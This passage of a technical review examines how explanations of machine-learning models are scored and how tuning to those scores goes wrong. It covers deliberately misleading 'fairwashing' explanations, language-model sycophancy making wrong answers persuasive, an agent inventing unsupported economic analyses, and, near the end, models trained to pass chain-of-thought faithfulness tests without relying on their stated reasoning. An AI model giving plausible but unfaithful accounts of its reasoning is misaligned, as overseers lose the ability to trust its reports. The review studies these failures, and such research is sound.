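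The same explainer would probably fail Hedström and colleagues' efficient test, which gives higher scores when entropy rises, because an almost blank map has very low entropy. But an explainer could easily target that test by drawing a neat shape when the model is confident and noise when it isn't. Adding noise that changes from run to run is enough to raise the score on the original test, and Binder and colleagues warn that chasing a better score may require making the explanation less faithful. One of the 2018 reviewers foresaw part of this, writing that the method "can't identify really good explanations, only bad ones" and that optimising for it would not take the field much further.

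## Revising explanations until people find them short and convincing

Removal tests and randomisation tests have their faults, but they all run the model. A plausibility score only compares an explanation $E$ with a human reference $H$:

$$\text{plausibility} = \text{similarity}(E, H)$$

A score for how short and convincing people find an explanation doesn't depend on how the model reached its output. If two classifiers give an X-ray the same diagnosis for different reasons, any given explanation scores equally well for both. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) raises this objection to every metric that checks explanations against prior knowledge.

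Plausibility is still a popular target. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* by Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed explainers proposed between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers that evaluated their explainer quantitatively, 68 measured plausibility, which made it the most common of the review's twelve criteria. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) cite these figures in their paper on explainable AI (XAI), *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*

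### Turning human opinion into a number

For overlap scores such as token F1 and the pointing game, people supply the markings once, and a developer can then score any number of explanations against those markings.

The same calculation can measure fidelity or plausibility, depending on where the reference comes from. In its catalogue of metrics, DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, calls it a fidelity test when the way the data were generated determines the right answer, and a plausibility test when people supplied the answer. By this definition, Zhou and Shah's test with planted words measured fidelity, while comparing an explanation with a radiologist's outline of a diseased lung measures plausibility.

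In other studies, people rate the explanations, so the choice of raters matters. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor notices that the reasoning is wrong. They also object to using one person's explanation as the standard when people reasonably disagree, for instance about why a post counts as hate speech. If the model's actual reason matches a different annotator's, a faithful explanation gets a lower score.

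Language models can also do the rating, which makes it cheap enough to repeat after every revision.

### A hospital's label in an X-ray

Suppose a classifier is trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two hospitals, one of which treats far more pneumonia than the other. Each hospital prints its own label in the corner of the image, and the classifier has learned to use these labels. For one patient, covering the label lowers the predicted probability of pneumonia by 0.62, while covering a cloudy patch in the lung lowers it by only 0.07.

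A faithful saliency map would highlight the label. Radiologists who mark the evidence for pneumonia would outline the cloudy patch, so the faithful map would count as a miss in the pointing game. A developer who chose between explainers by this score would discard the one that revealed the problem.

The same thing can happen gradually when a developer tunes a single explainer. Let $g$ be the faithful attributions, $h$ the radiologists' markings on the same scale, and $\beta$ the weight on agreeing with the radiologists. The attributions $w$ that minimise

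$$(1-\beta)\,\|w-g\|^2 + \beta\,\|w-h\|^2$$

are $w = (1-\beta)g + \beta h$. With $g = (0.62, 0.07)$ for the label and the patch, and $h = (0, 0.62)$, the results are:

| Weight on agreement, $\beta$ | Importance of the label | Importance of the lung patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.62 |

The patch overtakes the label in importance at $\beta \approx 0.47$. If the software displays only the most important region, the label then disappears from the display, even though it still has nearly half of the total importance. A doctor would see an explanation that looks like good radiology, and might not find out about the label until the classifier performed badly at a third hospital.

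A removal test would detect this, since covering the patch lowers the probability by 0.07, while the tuned explanation at $\beta = 0.5$ implies a drop of 0.35. But the developer has to look at that result separately, because in a combined score the gain in plausibility can outweigh the loss in faithfulness.

Developers can also raise the plausibility score in a good way, by cropping the labels out of the training images and retraining the classifier. The faithful map should then move to the lung because the model has changed. Nauta and colleagues report a related criticism from earlier work, that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable evaluates the model and not the explanation's faithfulness. Higher plausibility is encouraging when a developer has improved the model and kept the explainer fixed, but if only the explainer has changed, it shows only that the explanations have moved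 closer to what people expected.

### What a length limit leaves out

People generally prefer short explanations, and a length limit can remove a real cause without anyone intending to hide it. In an invented example, a credit model turns down an applicant. Income contributes 0.20 to the decision, existing debt 0.15 and length of credit history 0.10. Neighbourhood contributes 0.40, but the data split it across five columns, such as postcode and local house prices, which contribute 0.08 each.

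An explanation limited to three features lists income, debt and credit history, which are all true causes and in the right order. But the largest cause, the neighbourhood, is missing because no single column about it makes the list. The three listed features account for only 0.45 of the total 0.85, or 53%, and a reader can't know this unless the explanation includes that figure.

Grouping related columns before applying the limit would fix this example if the developer knows which columns belong together. It wouldn't help with small, unrelated causes. Llama 3's omissions in Puli and colleagues' test suggest that asking a language model to be brief carries a similar risk.

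### High fidelity and misplaced trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether people would trust a bad model after seeing an explanation designed to please them. They used court data on about 32,000 defendants released on bail, and asked 47 law students which of the 37 features a model should use or avoid when predicting who is too risky to release. The students most wanted it to avoid race and gender, and to use previous jail terms and failures to appear in court.

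Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that went against the students' wishes by using race and gender and leaving out both features they wanted. The classifier was a readable list of if-then rules, so the researchers could show people the classifier itself and find out whether they would trust it.

To explain the classifier, they adapted software that searches for short rule lists with high fidelity to it. They removed every candidate rule that mentioned race or gender, and gave lists extra credit for including the features the students wanted. They also made two comparison explanations, and showed 41 of the students either the classifier's own rules or one of the three explanations. Each student said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

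| What the student saw | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

With about ten students per group, the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance. The instructions had also warned the students that the explanations showed only correlations.

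The fidelity scores did not help identify the misleading explanations. A developer who asked users to choose between the explanations in the second and fourth rows would end up with the misleading one, even without intending to fairwash, and would lose only 0.7 percentage points of fidelity.

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead. Suppose two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, and the model predicts 1 when $x_2 \ge 0$. An explanation that predicts 1 when $x_1 \ge 0$ agrees with the model on every input. If the model shouldn't use $x_2$ but may use $x_1$, the explanation hides the model's use of $x_2$. Real features are rarely identical, but the bail data evidently contained enough other information about defendants to stand in for race and gender.

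Letting people ask questions may help. The remaining six students could explore several explanations, for example by asking how the classifier treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the classifier. Six students are too few to show much on their own.

Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which people often found language models' explanations of their own answers persuasive, even when the answers were wrong. They suggest this is partly because the models tend to agree with their users, a habit called sycophancy, and are trained to produce coherent and helpful text. The bail explanations had to leave out a bad reason to persuade people, but a language model can write a good-sounding argument for almost any answer.

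### Eleven versions of the same advice

Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, had a language model revise an explanation ten times. They trained a random forest to predict rice yields on 28 fields in Fukushima, Japan, using 66 observations and 37 input variables, and used SHAP to find which variables mattered most. They gave the SHAP plot to the language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote advice for farmers (Round 0). In each of the next ten rounds, the model proposed further analyses of the data, wrote the code for them, and rewrote its advice using the results.

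Twelve crop scientists and 14 language models scored all 11 versions from 1 to 7 on specificity, clarity, conciseness, practicality, relevance to the context, attention to costs and scientific credibility. They saw the versions in random order and didn't know which round each came from. These are the average scores:

| Judges | Round 0 | Highest score | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (Round 3) | 2.64 |
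| Language models | 4.78 | 6.21 (Round 4) | 5.18 |

The scientists' ratings of the advice rose by about a third and the language models' ratings rose by 30%, then both declined. By Round 10, the scientists rated the advice lower than the original, while the language models still rated it higher.

The language models gave scores 1.4 to 2.3 points higher than the scientists did on every criterion. But they ranked the rounds in a similar order, and as a panel their scores peaked within one round of the scientists' on all seven criteria and on the average. Individual models were much less reliable. Gemini 3.0 Pro came that close on seven of these eight measures, but Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, did so on only one.

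Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute the decline to wordiness and to abstract reasoning that the data didn't support. In the clearest example, the agent calculated returns on investment from Round 4 and later ran financial risk simulations, although the dataset contained no economic variables. The scientists' scores for attention to costs rose over the rounds and were still 4.50 in Round 10. Those scores measure whether the advice addresses costs, so advice based on invented economics can still score well.

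None of the seven criteria covers whether the advice matches the random forest or its SHAP values. The study therefore measured perceived quality, not faithfulness, and the two may already have diverged by the best-rated round. The advice changed from keeping the fields under shallow water in hot periods in Round 0 to keeping the water 3–5 cm deep in cool periods and never below 2 cm in Round 3. Water depth isn't among the 37 variables, so those figures can't come from the yield model. They may be good farming advice, but a farmer could easily mistake them for findings from the data. The scientists also rewarded specific numbers like these. Specificity scores rose 2.17 points between Round 0 and their peak, more than scores for any other criterion.

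The agent revised without seeing any scores, so the later decline isn't a case of overfitting to the judges. Yamaguchi and colleagues propose checking a set of language models against expert ratings, excluding any related to the model that writes the advice, and stopping the revisions when the remaining judges' scores peak. An expert would then review the chosen version. This should avoid the bloated later rounds, but in this study it would have selected a version with the unsupported water depths or one close to it. The expert would catch the unsupported depths only by comparing the advice with the model it explains.

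### Revising against prediction errors

A loop that used wrong predictions as feedback instead didn't show the same decline. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) describes RashomonLLM, a system of three language-model agents. One writes an explanation as a set of rules, another uses the rules to make predictions, and the third examines the wrong predictions and revises the rules.

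Li tested it on records from Kuaishou, a Chinese live-streaming platform, where the task was to predict whether a user would click on a stream. The original rules linked clicks to expensive phones, among other things. After the first revision, the rules relied on how often the user had clicked before and how much they had watched, whatever their phone cost. Accuracy on 1,000 held-out records changed as follows:

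| Revisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 66.8% |
| 1 | 74.7% |
| 2 | 76.7% |
| 3 | 77.1% |

The fidelity score, which Li measured on the same records over ten rounds, also rose at first and then levelled off. The first revision improved accuracy by 79 records in 1,000, but the third by only four, which could be chance. The records may not be entirely fresh, because the errors that prompted the revisions came from a validation set and Li describes the accuracies as validation results. But the final system was also 77.1% accurate on the main test set, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from overfitting.

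Li uses "fidelity" to mean how well an explanation captures the real relationships in the data, which is different from faithfulness to a model. An explanation of the X-ray classifier that mentioned only the lungs could have high fidelity in Li's sense, since lungs do show pneumonia, and still be wrong about the classifier. Fidelity and faithfulness are closer for RashomonLLM, because the agent that makes the predictions has instructions to rely strictly on the rules. When Li replaced the explanations with irrelevant text of the same length, accuracy fell to 71.1%, so the predictions depended on the explanations' content.

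The two studies measured different things on different tasks, so they don't prove that one kind of loop is better, but the difference in feedback probably matters. A marketing team might find it believable that people with expensive phones click more, but the reflection agent dropped that rule because it led to wrong predictions. By contrast, nothing in Yamaguchi and colleagues' loop could show that a water depth was unsupported. Li does not claim that people trust RashomonLLM's explanations or make better decisions with them.

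### Should plausibility count at all?

Jin and colleagues recommend against evaluating or optimising explanations for plausibility. They argue that even if every explanation is faithful, some will make a wrong prediction look right, and people are more likely to accept a prediction when the reason given for it is convincing.

They support this with two theorems about people who work with a model. A simple version shows the idea. Let the model be right with probability $A_M$ and the person, working alone, with probability $A_H$. The person accepts a fraction $a_1$ of the model's right answers and $a_0$ of its wrong ones. If the person answers the rejected cases with their usual accuracy, the team's accuracy is

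$$A_M a_1 + \big[A_M(1-a_1) + (1-A_M)(1-a_0)\big]A_H$$

If explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong answers, $a_1$ and $a_0$ are equal. The formula then reduces to a weighted average of $A_M$ and $A_H$, so the team can never beat the better of the two. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time and the person 70%:

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Team accuracy |
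|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 85.8% |
| 95% | 90% | 80.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 80.0% |

In the second row, the explanations for wrong answers are more convincing than in the first, and nearly all the benefit of having a person involved is gone. In the third row, the person adds essentially no benefit.

The theorems assume that acceptance depends on how plausible the explanation is. In practice, a radiologist who sees clear lungs may reject a pneumonia diagnosis however plausible its explanation looks, so real teams can do better than the theorems predict. The direction of the effect is still a good reason not to make every explanation more plausible.

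Jin and colleagues would allow plausibility as an intermediate step if developers tune explanations to look convincing when the model is right and unconvincing when it is wrong. Such tuning would help people catch errors, but it doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary explainer, which highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong, would score extremely well on that target.

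The case for plausibility starts from people's need to use explanations. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that explanations are ultimately meant to be useful, that people can't use what they don't understand, and that they can't make sense of an explanation unless it is plausible. In a research seminar talk, *Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?*, Stumpf complains that many studies of explanations never involve people. A faithful list of 40 attributions could score well in those studies and still be useless to a loan applicant.

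*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) goes further and argues for replacing strict fidelity with "contextual plausibility", partly because the users in its research never asked how the algorithm worked. Some experts it quotes were more cautious. One distinguished false statements from correct information that had played no part in the original classification, and another warned that a false explanation could do more harm in medicine. But correct additions can mislead too. A cloudy patch does suggest pneumonia, but adding that fact to an explanation would mislead a doctor who took it for the classifier's reason.

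Herrewijnen and colleagues want explanations that help people act, but hold that acting on an unfaithful explanation isn't safe. They propose using a language model to translate the output of a faithful explainer into plain language suited to the reader. They acknowledge that the translation can exaggerate, leave things out or invent causes, so they recommend tightly constrained prompts, a fixed output format and a separate check of the result.

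Much of this disagreement is about whether an explanation must match people's expectations for them to understand it. In a good counterexample from Jin and colleagues, a classifier tells bees from flies by relying on the flower in the photograph. A saliency map over the flower is confusing, but the same map with a caption naming the flower is easy to understand, even though nobody would choose to recognise a bee by a flower. "The classifier relied on the hospital's label" is equally short and clear, and it would score zero for overlap with the radiologists' markings. A developer can make explanations easier to read by revising their wording and layout without changing the reasons or their weights.

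## Tuned descriptions of what goes on inside a model

A saliency map can show that a classifier used the corner of an X-ray, but a person still has to recognise that the corner contains the hospital's label. Researchers who study large language models want to identify the concepts a model uses by examining its internal activity. At each layer, the model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called its activation. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Developers therefore train a second network to rewrite the activations in a more readable form, and they tune this network to a separate set of scores.

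### Sparse autoencoders and their two scores

Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, uses 2,304 numbers per token at each layer. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model fits far more concepts than that into the same space by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. In the basic version that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe, an encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list $h$ that is mostly zeros, and a decoder rebuilds $x$ from it:

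$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $h$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_D$ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Together the columns form a dictionary. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second adds up the sizes of the active latents. A larger $\lambda$ makes the autoencoder sparser. Newer designs such as TopK keep only the $k$ largest latents and need no penalty.

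Developers compare versions by plotting reconstruction against L0, the average number of latents active per token, and prefer the version that reconstructs better at the same L0. They measure reconstruction by explained variance, or by how much of the language model's performance remains when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$. If the model's loss is 2.0 normally, 10.0 with the activation zeroed and 2.4 with the reconstruction, the autoencoder has recovered 95% of the loss.

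Karvonen and colleagues give an extreme example of how these scores can mislead. An infinitely wide autoencoder could be a lookup table, with one latent for every possible activation, and it would reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1.

### Absorption

A realistic autoencoder can also gain sparsity by merging concepts. Suppose a model represents "mammal" and "pig" by two perpendicular directions of length 1, $m$ and $p$. Text about pigs has the activation $m + p$, since pigs are mammals, and text about other mammals has the activation $m$. Here are two dictionaries that reconstruct both perfectly:

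| Dictionary | Latents active on pigs | Penalty on pigs (before multiplying by $\lambda$) |
|---|---|---|
| $m$ and $p$ | 2 | 2 |
| $m$ and $(m+p)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1 | 1.41 |

They do equally well on other mammals, so the loss always favours the second. But its "mammal" latent now means "mammal, except pigs", which researchers call feature absorption. Someone who used the latent to find every passage about mammals would miss the ones about pigs without knowing it. The exceptions can be arbitrary. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that works on 95% of them and inexplicably fails on the rest.

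They tested over 200 autoencoders of seven designs. Larger dictionaries reconstructed better but had more absorption, though the increase was slight in the Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow concepts at several levels. Matryoshka autoencoders had the least absorption but reconstructed slightly worse than TopK at the same sparsity, so a developer who relied on the usual plot of reconstruction against sparsity would have rejected them.

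### The wrong number of latents

The usual plot presents L0 as a free choice. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested this assumption on artificial activations made from 50 known features, with an average of 11 active at a time. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned all the features correctly, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. This wrong dictionary still had a lower squared error (2.73) than the true dictionary restricted to the same L0 (4.88).

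An autoencoder with too few active latents has to leave some features out. If two features often occur together, mixing some of the second into the latent for the first recovers part of what would otherwise be lost. If two features rarely occur together, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other, so a latent for French poetry might include a negative amount of a Harry Potter feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that below the true L0, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the reconstruction error. In a smaller experiment, they started training from the correct dictionary, and the autoencoder moved away from it.

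Setting L0 too high also produced mixtures, but many latents stayed correct. Lowering L0 to the right value during training repaired the damage, but raising it from too low a value did not fully repair it.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the latents were best at picking out labelled concepts at an L0 of around 200, whereas many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the L0 at which the dictionary's directions overlap least, because mixing makes them more alike. This method found the right value on the artificial data. On one Gemma layer, however, the overlap barely changed over a wide range of L0, and they recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. *SAEBench* suggests a lower L0, calling 50 to 150 a reasonable compromise across its scores, and notes that sparser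 latents are often easier for people to interpret. A developer who tunes for readable latents may therefore choose an L0 at which the latents are mixtures.

### Good scores on networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the randomisation tests for saliency maps to sparse autoencoders. They used the Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals, and in another they used the models as they were before training. They trained new autoencoders on each version.

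To score a latent, a language model reads passages that strongly activate the latent and writes a description of it. It then reads passages with some tokens marked and judges, from the description alone, whether the marks are in the right places. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped on the largest model and were somewhat better separated on small models. A control that gave each token a new random vector each time it appeared scored near chance.

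The descriptions of the random networks' latents may well be accurate. A random network still gives the word "small" a consistent starting vector, so a latent can respond to that word and be easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that latents in random networks usually responded to one or a few tokens, while those in trained networks responded to a wider variety in later layers. An average interpretability score doesn't capture this difference. They claim only that the score can't show that autoencoders have found something a trained model learned, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

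Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. They froze the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or let each decoder direction move only while its cosine similarity to its starting value stayed at 0.8 or more. Their main comparisons were:

| Test | Fully trained | Constrained |
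|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a labelled concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they describe the constrained versions as matching the trained ones. Most of the closest matches came from the loosest constraint, which leaves a good deal of room to learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some unrelated feature, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With the decoder completely frozen, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Concept detection barely changed, so it looks like the weakest of the four tests.

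Korznikov and colleagues got clearer evidence from artificial data, in which they hid 3,200 features, some common and some very rare, in 100 dimensions. All four designs reached an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. A developer comparing the designs by explained variance would have seen no difference. Unlike real concepts, the features occurred independently, but the researchers expect that more realistic data would only make recovery harder.

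### Benchmarks closer to practical use

*SAEBench* was meant to replace the two usual scores with tests closer to what people want from an autoencoder. It has eight tests, and better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on the others. Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five of the eight, including two that set latents to zero. One of these, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier of people's professions that has also learned to detect gender. It sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how much of the bias disappears. The other, targeted probe perturbation, sets the latents for one class to zero and checks that classifiers for the other classes still work.

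*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited both of those tests, and both did badly. Chanin, who also worked on *SAEBench*, trained 35 autoencoders on artificial data with known features and added a perfect one built from those features. Spurious correlation removal, at its standard setting of ten latents, ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35. With 500 latents, its score correlated at −0.64 with how well an autoencoder had recovered the features, so tuning to raise the score would tend to make the dictionary worse. On Gemma-2-2B, when the tests removed 500 latents, both gave lower scores as training went on.

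Part of the evidence for Matryoshka autoencoders therefore looks unreliable, but their advantages on absorption, concept detection and fact editing don't depend on these two tests.

Chanin also measured noise by training four similar Matryoshka variants from three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants beyond chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant won with each seed. A developer who ran such a benchmark once would get a clear ranking that mostly reflected the seed. The most reliable alternative was a concept-detection test that uses 113 datasets instead of five, but even this did poorly at telling similar variants apart. Interpretability ratings don't settle the choice between designs either. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports little discernible difference between three designs, whether people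 or a language model did the rating.

Results on practical tasks have been disappointing too. Chanin cites work in which ordinary classifiers beat those built on latents, and other work in which prompting steered a model better than latents did. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined the most informative latent for each of many classification tasks, and found that some of these latents had incorrect automatic labels and others seemed unrelated to the task's subject.

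A correctly labelled latent may still have little effect on the output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) applied SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to 116 latents in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, then changed each latent and measured the effect on the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". When a small neural network was used to read sentiment from the latents, the three methods' rankings had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other but only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects, so a developer who checked one method against another would have been falsely reassured. The methods did not predict the direction of the effects at all.

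### Revising the description of a neuron

A written description can be tuned as directly as a dictionary. The standard score treats it as a forecast. A simulator, usually a language model, reads the description $E$ and some text $x$ and predicts the neuron's activation, $\hat{a}(x \mid E)$. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations:

$$\text{Score}(E) = \mathrm{Corr}\big(\hat{a}(x \mid E),\, a(x)\big)$$

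*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses this score to revise descriptions. The system first splits a rough description into separate meanings, because many neurons respond to more than one. For each meaning, it gives a language model the earlier descriptions and their scores, and the model writes eight new candidates. The system keeps the best and repeats this for up to five rounds. On three language models, the average score rose by 0.05 to 0.10 at every layer tested, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in the Llama model's fifth layer.

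Some of this gain may be luck. The system scores candidate descriptions on text that wasn't used to write them, but the paper doesn't mention a separate set of text for the final scores. Five rounds of eight make 40 candidates. By the earlier formula for the best of many, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03 would give the winner an apparent lead of about 0.065. Liu and colleagues don't report the size of the errors, so the share due to luck could be smaller. Averaging over the 200 neurons per layer wouldn't remove it, because the system selects a winner for each neuron. Scoring the winners once on fresh text would show how much of the gain is luck, with little extra computation.

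The choice of score also matters. A simple way to test a score is to make a correct description too broad or too narrow and see whether the score falls. For example, a hypothetical latent might respond to passages about dogs, which make up one passage in 1,000. Passages about animals are 20 times as common, and one dog passage in 20 is about poodles.

| Description | Recall | Precision | Accuracy on a balanced test | Correlation on ordinary text |
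|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Animals | 100% | 5% | 99% | 0.22 |
| Poodles | 5% | 100% | 52.5% | 0.22 |

Recall, here the share of activating passages that a description covers, does not detect descriptions that are too broad, and precision does not detect those that are too narrow. A balanced test, like the one Korznikov and colleagues used, has equal numbers of activating and random passages. It hardly penalises a broad description such as "animals", because few random passages mention an animal. A developer who tuned descriptions to score well on this test would have little reason to make them specific.

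Correlation passes both checks only when it is measured on ordinary text. Liu and colleagues define their objective on passages that strongly activate the neuron, and these may contain few of the near misses that would show a description is too broad. An older method described one neuron as responding to the names of certain US towns, mostly in connection with their universities. NeuronScope produced three descriptions of the same neuron: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for particular institutions, and the name of any town in the world. If the older description is right, the last of these is far too broad, which could be checked by testing the neuron on passages about Paris or Nairobi.

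### Matching a network to an algorithm

Some researchers go beyond individual latents and neurons and propose a whole algorithm for what a network does. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out a theory for testing such proposals, partly to avoid "just-so" stories unconnected to the model's workings. For example, given a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should predict "Juana" as the recipient. A proposed algorithm records in a single internal variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person's name.

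To test the proposal, an experimenter takes the part of the network's activation that supposedly holds this variable and replaces it with the same part from a sentence in which Juana is the giver. If the proposal is right, the network should now predict "Kristi". The score is the share of such swaps that produce the answer the algorithm would give. The variable is rarely stored in a few separate neurons, so before making any swaps, the experimenter trains a reversible map of the activation that gathers the variable in one place. This map is usually linear, roughly a rotation.

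Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on the map, almost any algorithm that solves the task fits any network that does. Two of their assumptions do most of the work. Every input must leave a different activation at each layer, and each layer must have some activation that leads to each possible output. The map can then recognise the input from its activation, work out the algorithm's variable for itself and store the value where the experimenter will swap it. After the swap, the reverse map can pick an activation that makes the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires. All the network contributes is a distinct code for each input and a way to produce each output. (The other assumptions are that the inputs can be listed, that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers, and that the network solves the task.)

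The theorem shows only that such a map exists, and training might never find it. But Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on Pythia models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all, and the maps scored 100% on the swap test for sentences like the one about the mango. The score came from a held-out test set, so testing on new sentences doesn't expose the problem. Flexible maps didn't always succeed. On a task about comparing numbers, one proposed algorithm stayed near 50% with every map they tried, which they attribute to the maps being too small.

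Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this result. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a linear map came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, while an eight-layer map did so at every stage of the model's training, including before it began. But the restriction assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and there is good evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways. A linear test could therefore reject a correct algorithm.

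Sutter and colleagues point to remedies from an older debate about probes, small classifiers that read information out of a network. Researchers measured how much a probe could memorise by itself, reported accuracy alongside complexity, or penalised the probe for the length of its description. None of these settled how complex a probe should be, and the same question is open for maps. Reporting the score for maps of increasing size, on both the trained network and a random copy, would at least show when the score starts to reflect the map's own capacity. In the 410-million-parameter model, one- and two-layer maps reached a perfect score only as training progressed, so a fit with a map that small is better evidence about the network than a fit with eight layers.

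## Training language models to score well on faithfulness of their reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Some researchers want to use this text to monitor what models are doing. Because the same model writes the reasoning and gives the answer, a developer can raise a faithfulness score by training the model itself. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, suggests using faithfulness tests for such training.

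Training changes how the model answers questions as well as the reasoning it writes down. If the faithfulness score rises, the model may be relying more on its stated reasoning, which would be an improvement. It may also have learned to write reasoning that scores well on the test without relying on it any more than before.

### How written reasoning is scored

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained models on these scores, using six of them:

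| Test | What the experimenter does | Expected result if the reasoning is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts off a third of the reasoning | Confidence in the answer falls |
| Adding a mistake | Swaps a word for its opposite and has the model continue | Confidence falls |
| Filler | Replaces the reasoning with dots | Confidence falls |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the first part and has the model continue | Confidence stays the same |
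| CC-SHAP | Computes which input words drive the answer and which drive the reasoning | The two sets of Shapley values are similar |
| Unlearning | Trains the model to forget one step of the reasoning | The answer changes |

The first four scores use the probability the model assigns to its original answer among the options in a multiple-choice question. If cutting the reasoning short lowers that probability from 0.90 to 0.60, the early-answering score is 0.30. A higher score is better except for paraphrasing, where the change should be close to zero.

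The unlearning test comes from *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025). The experimenter adjusts the model's weights to make the informative words in one step less likely, with a penalty for changing its output on other steps, and then asks the question again. Sun and colleagues' score is the share of steps for which the answer changes, so two steps out of five would give 0.4. The test takes about 20 minutes per question, compared with 0.04 seconds for early answering. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes checking whether the model has become less likely to write the step and whether its answers to other questions have stayed the same. But according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, other researchers found that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text can also affect the score substantially.

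Most of these tests check whether the answer depends on the reasoning. An answer can depend on reasoning that leaves out something important. Suppose a wrong hint in the question leads a model to write a slanted calculation and then base its answer on it. Removing the calculation would change the answer, so the reasoning would score well even though it never mentions the hint. A low score can also be misleading, because a model may not need written steps to answer an easy question.

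Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that the same model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, and that removing a comma can change its output. They recommend against treating a single run as conclusive.

### A perfect score for mentioning everything

Other tests examine what an explanation mentions. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model judged whether a description implied that an older man was outdoors. The model first gave a 99.8% probability that the description left this open. After the researchers inserted "greyish" before "building", it gave a 93.8% probability that the man was outdoors, but its explanation didn't mention "greyish".

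Let $I = 1$ if an inserted word changes the prediction, and $E = 1$ if the explanation mentions the word. The original version of this test, the counterfactual test, looks only at insertions that changed the prediction and measures how often the explanation mentions them:

$$\text{score} = P(E = 1 \mid I = 1)$$

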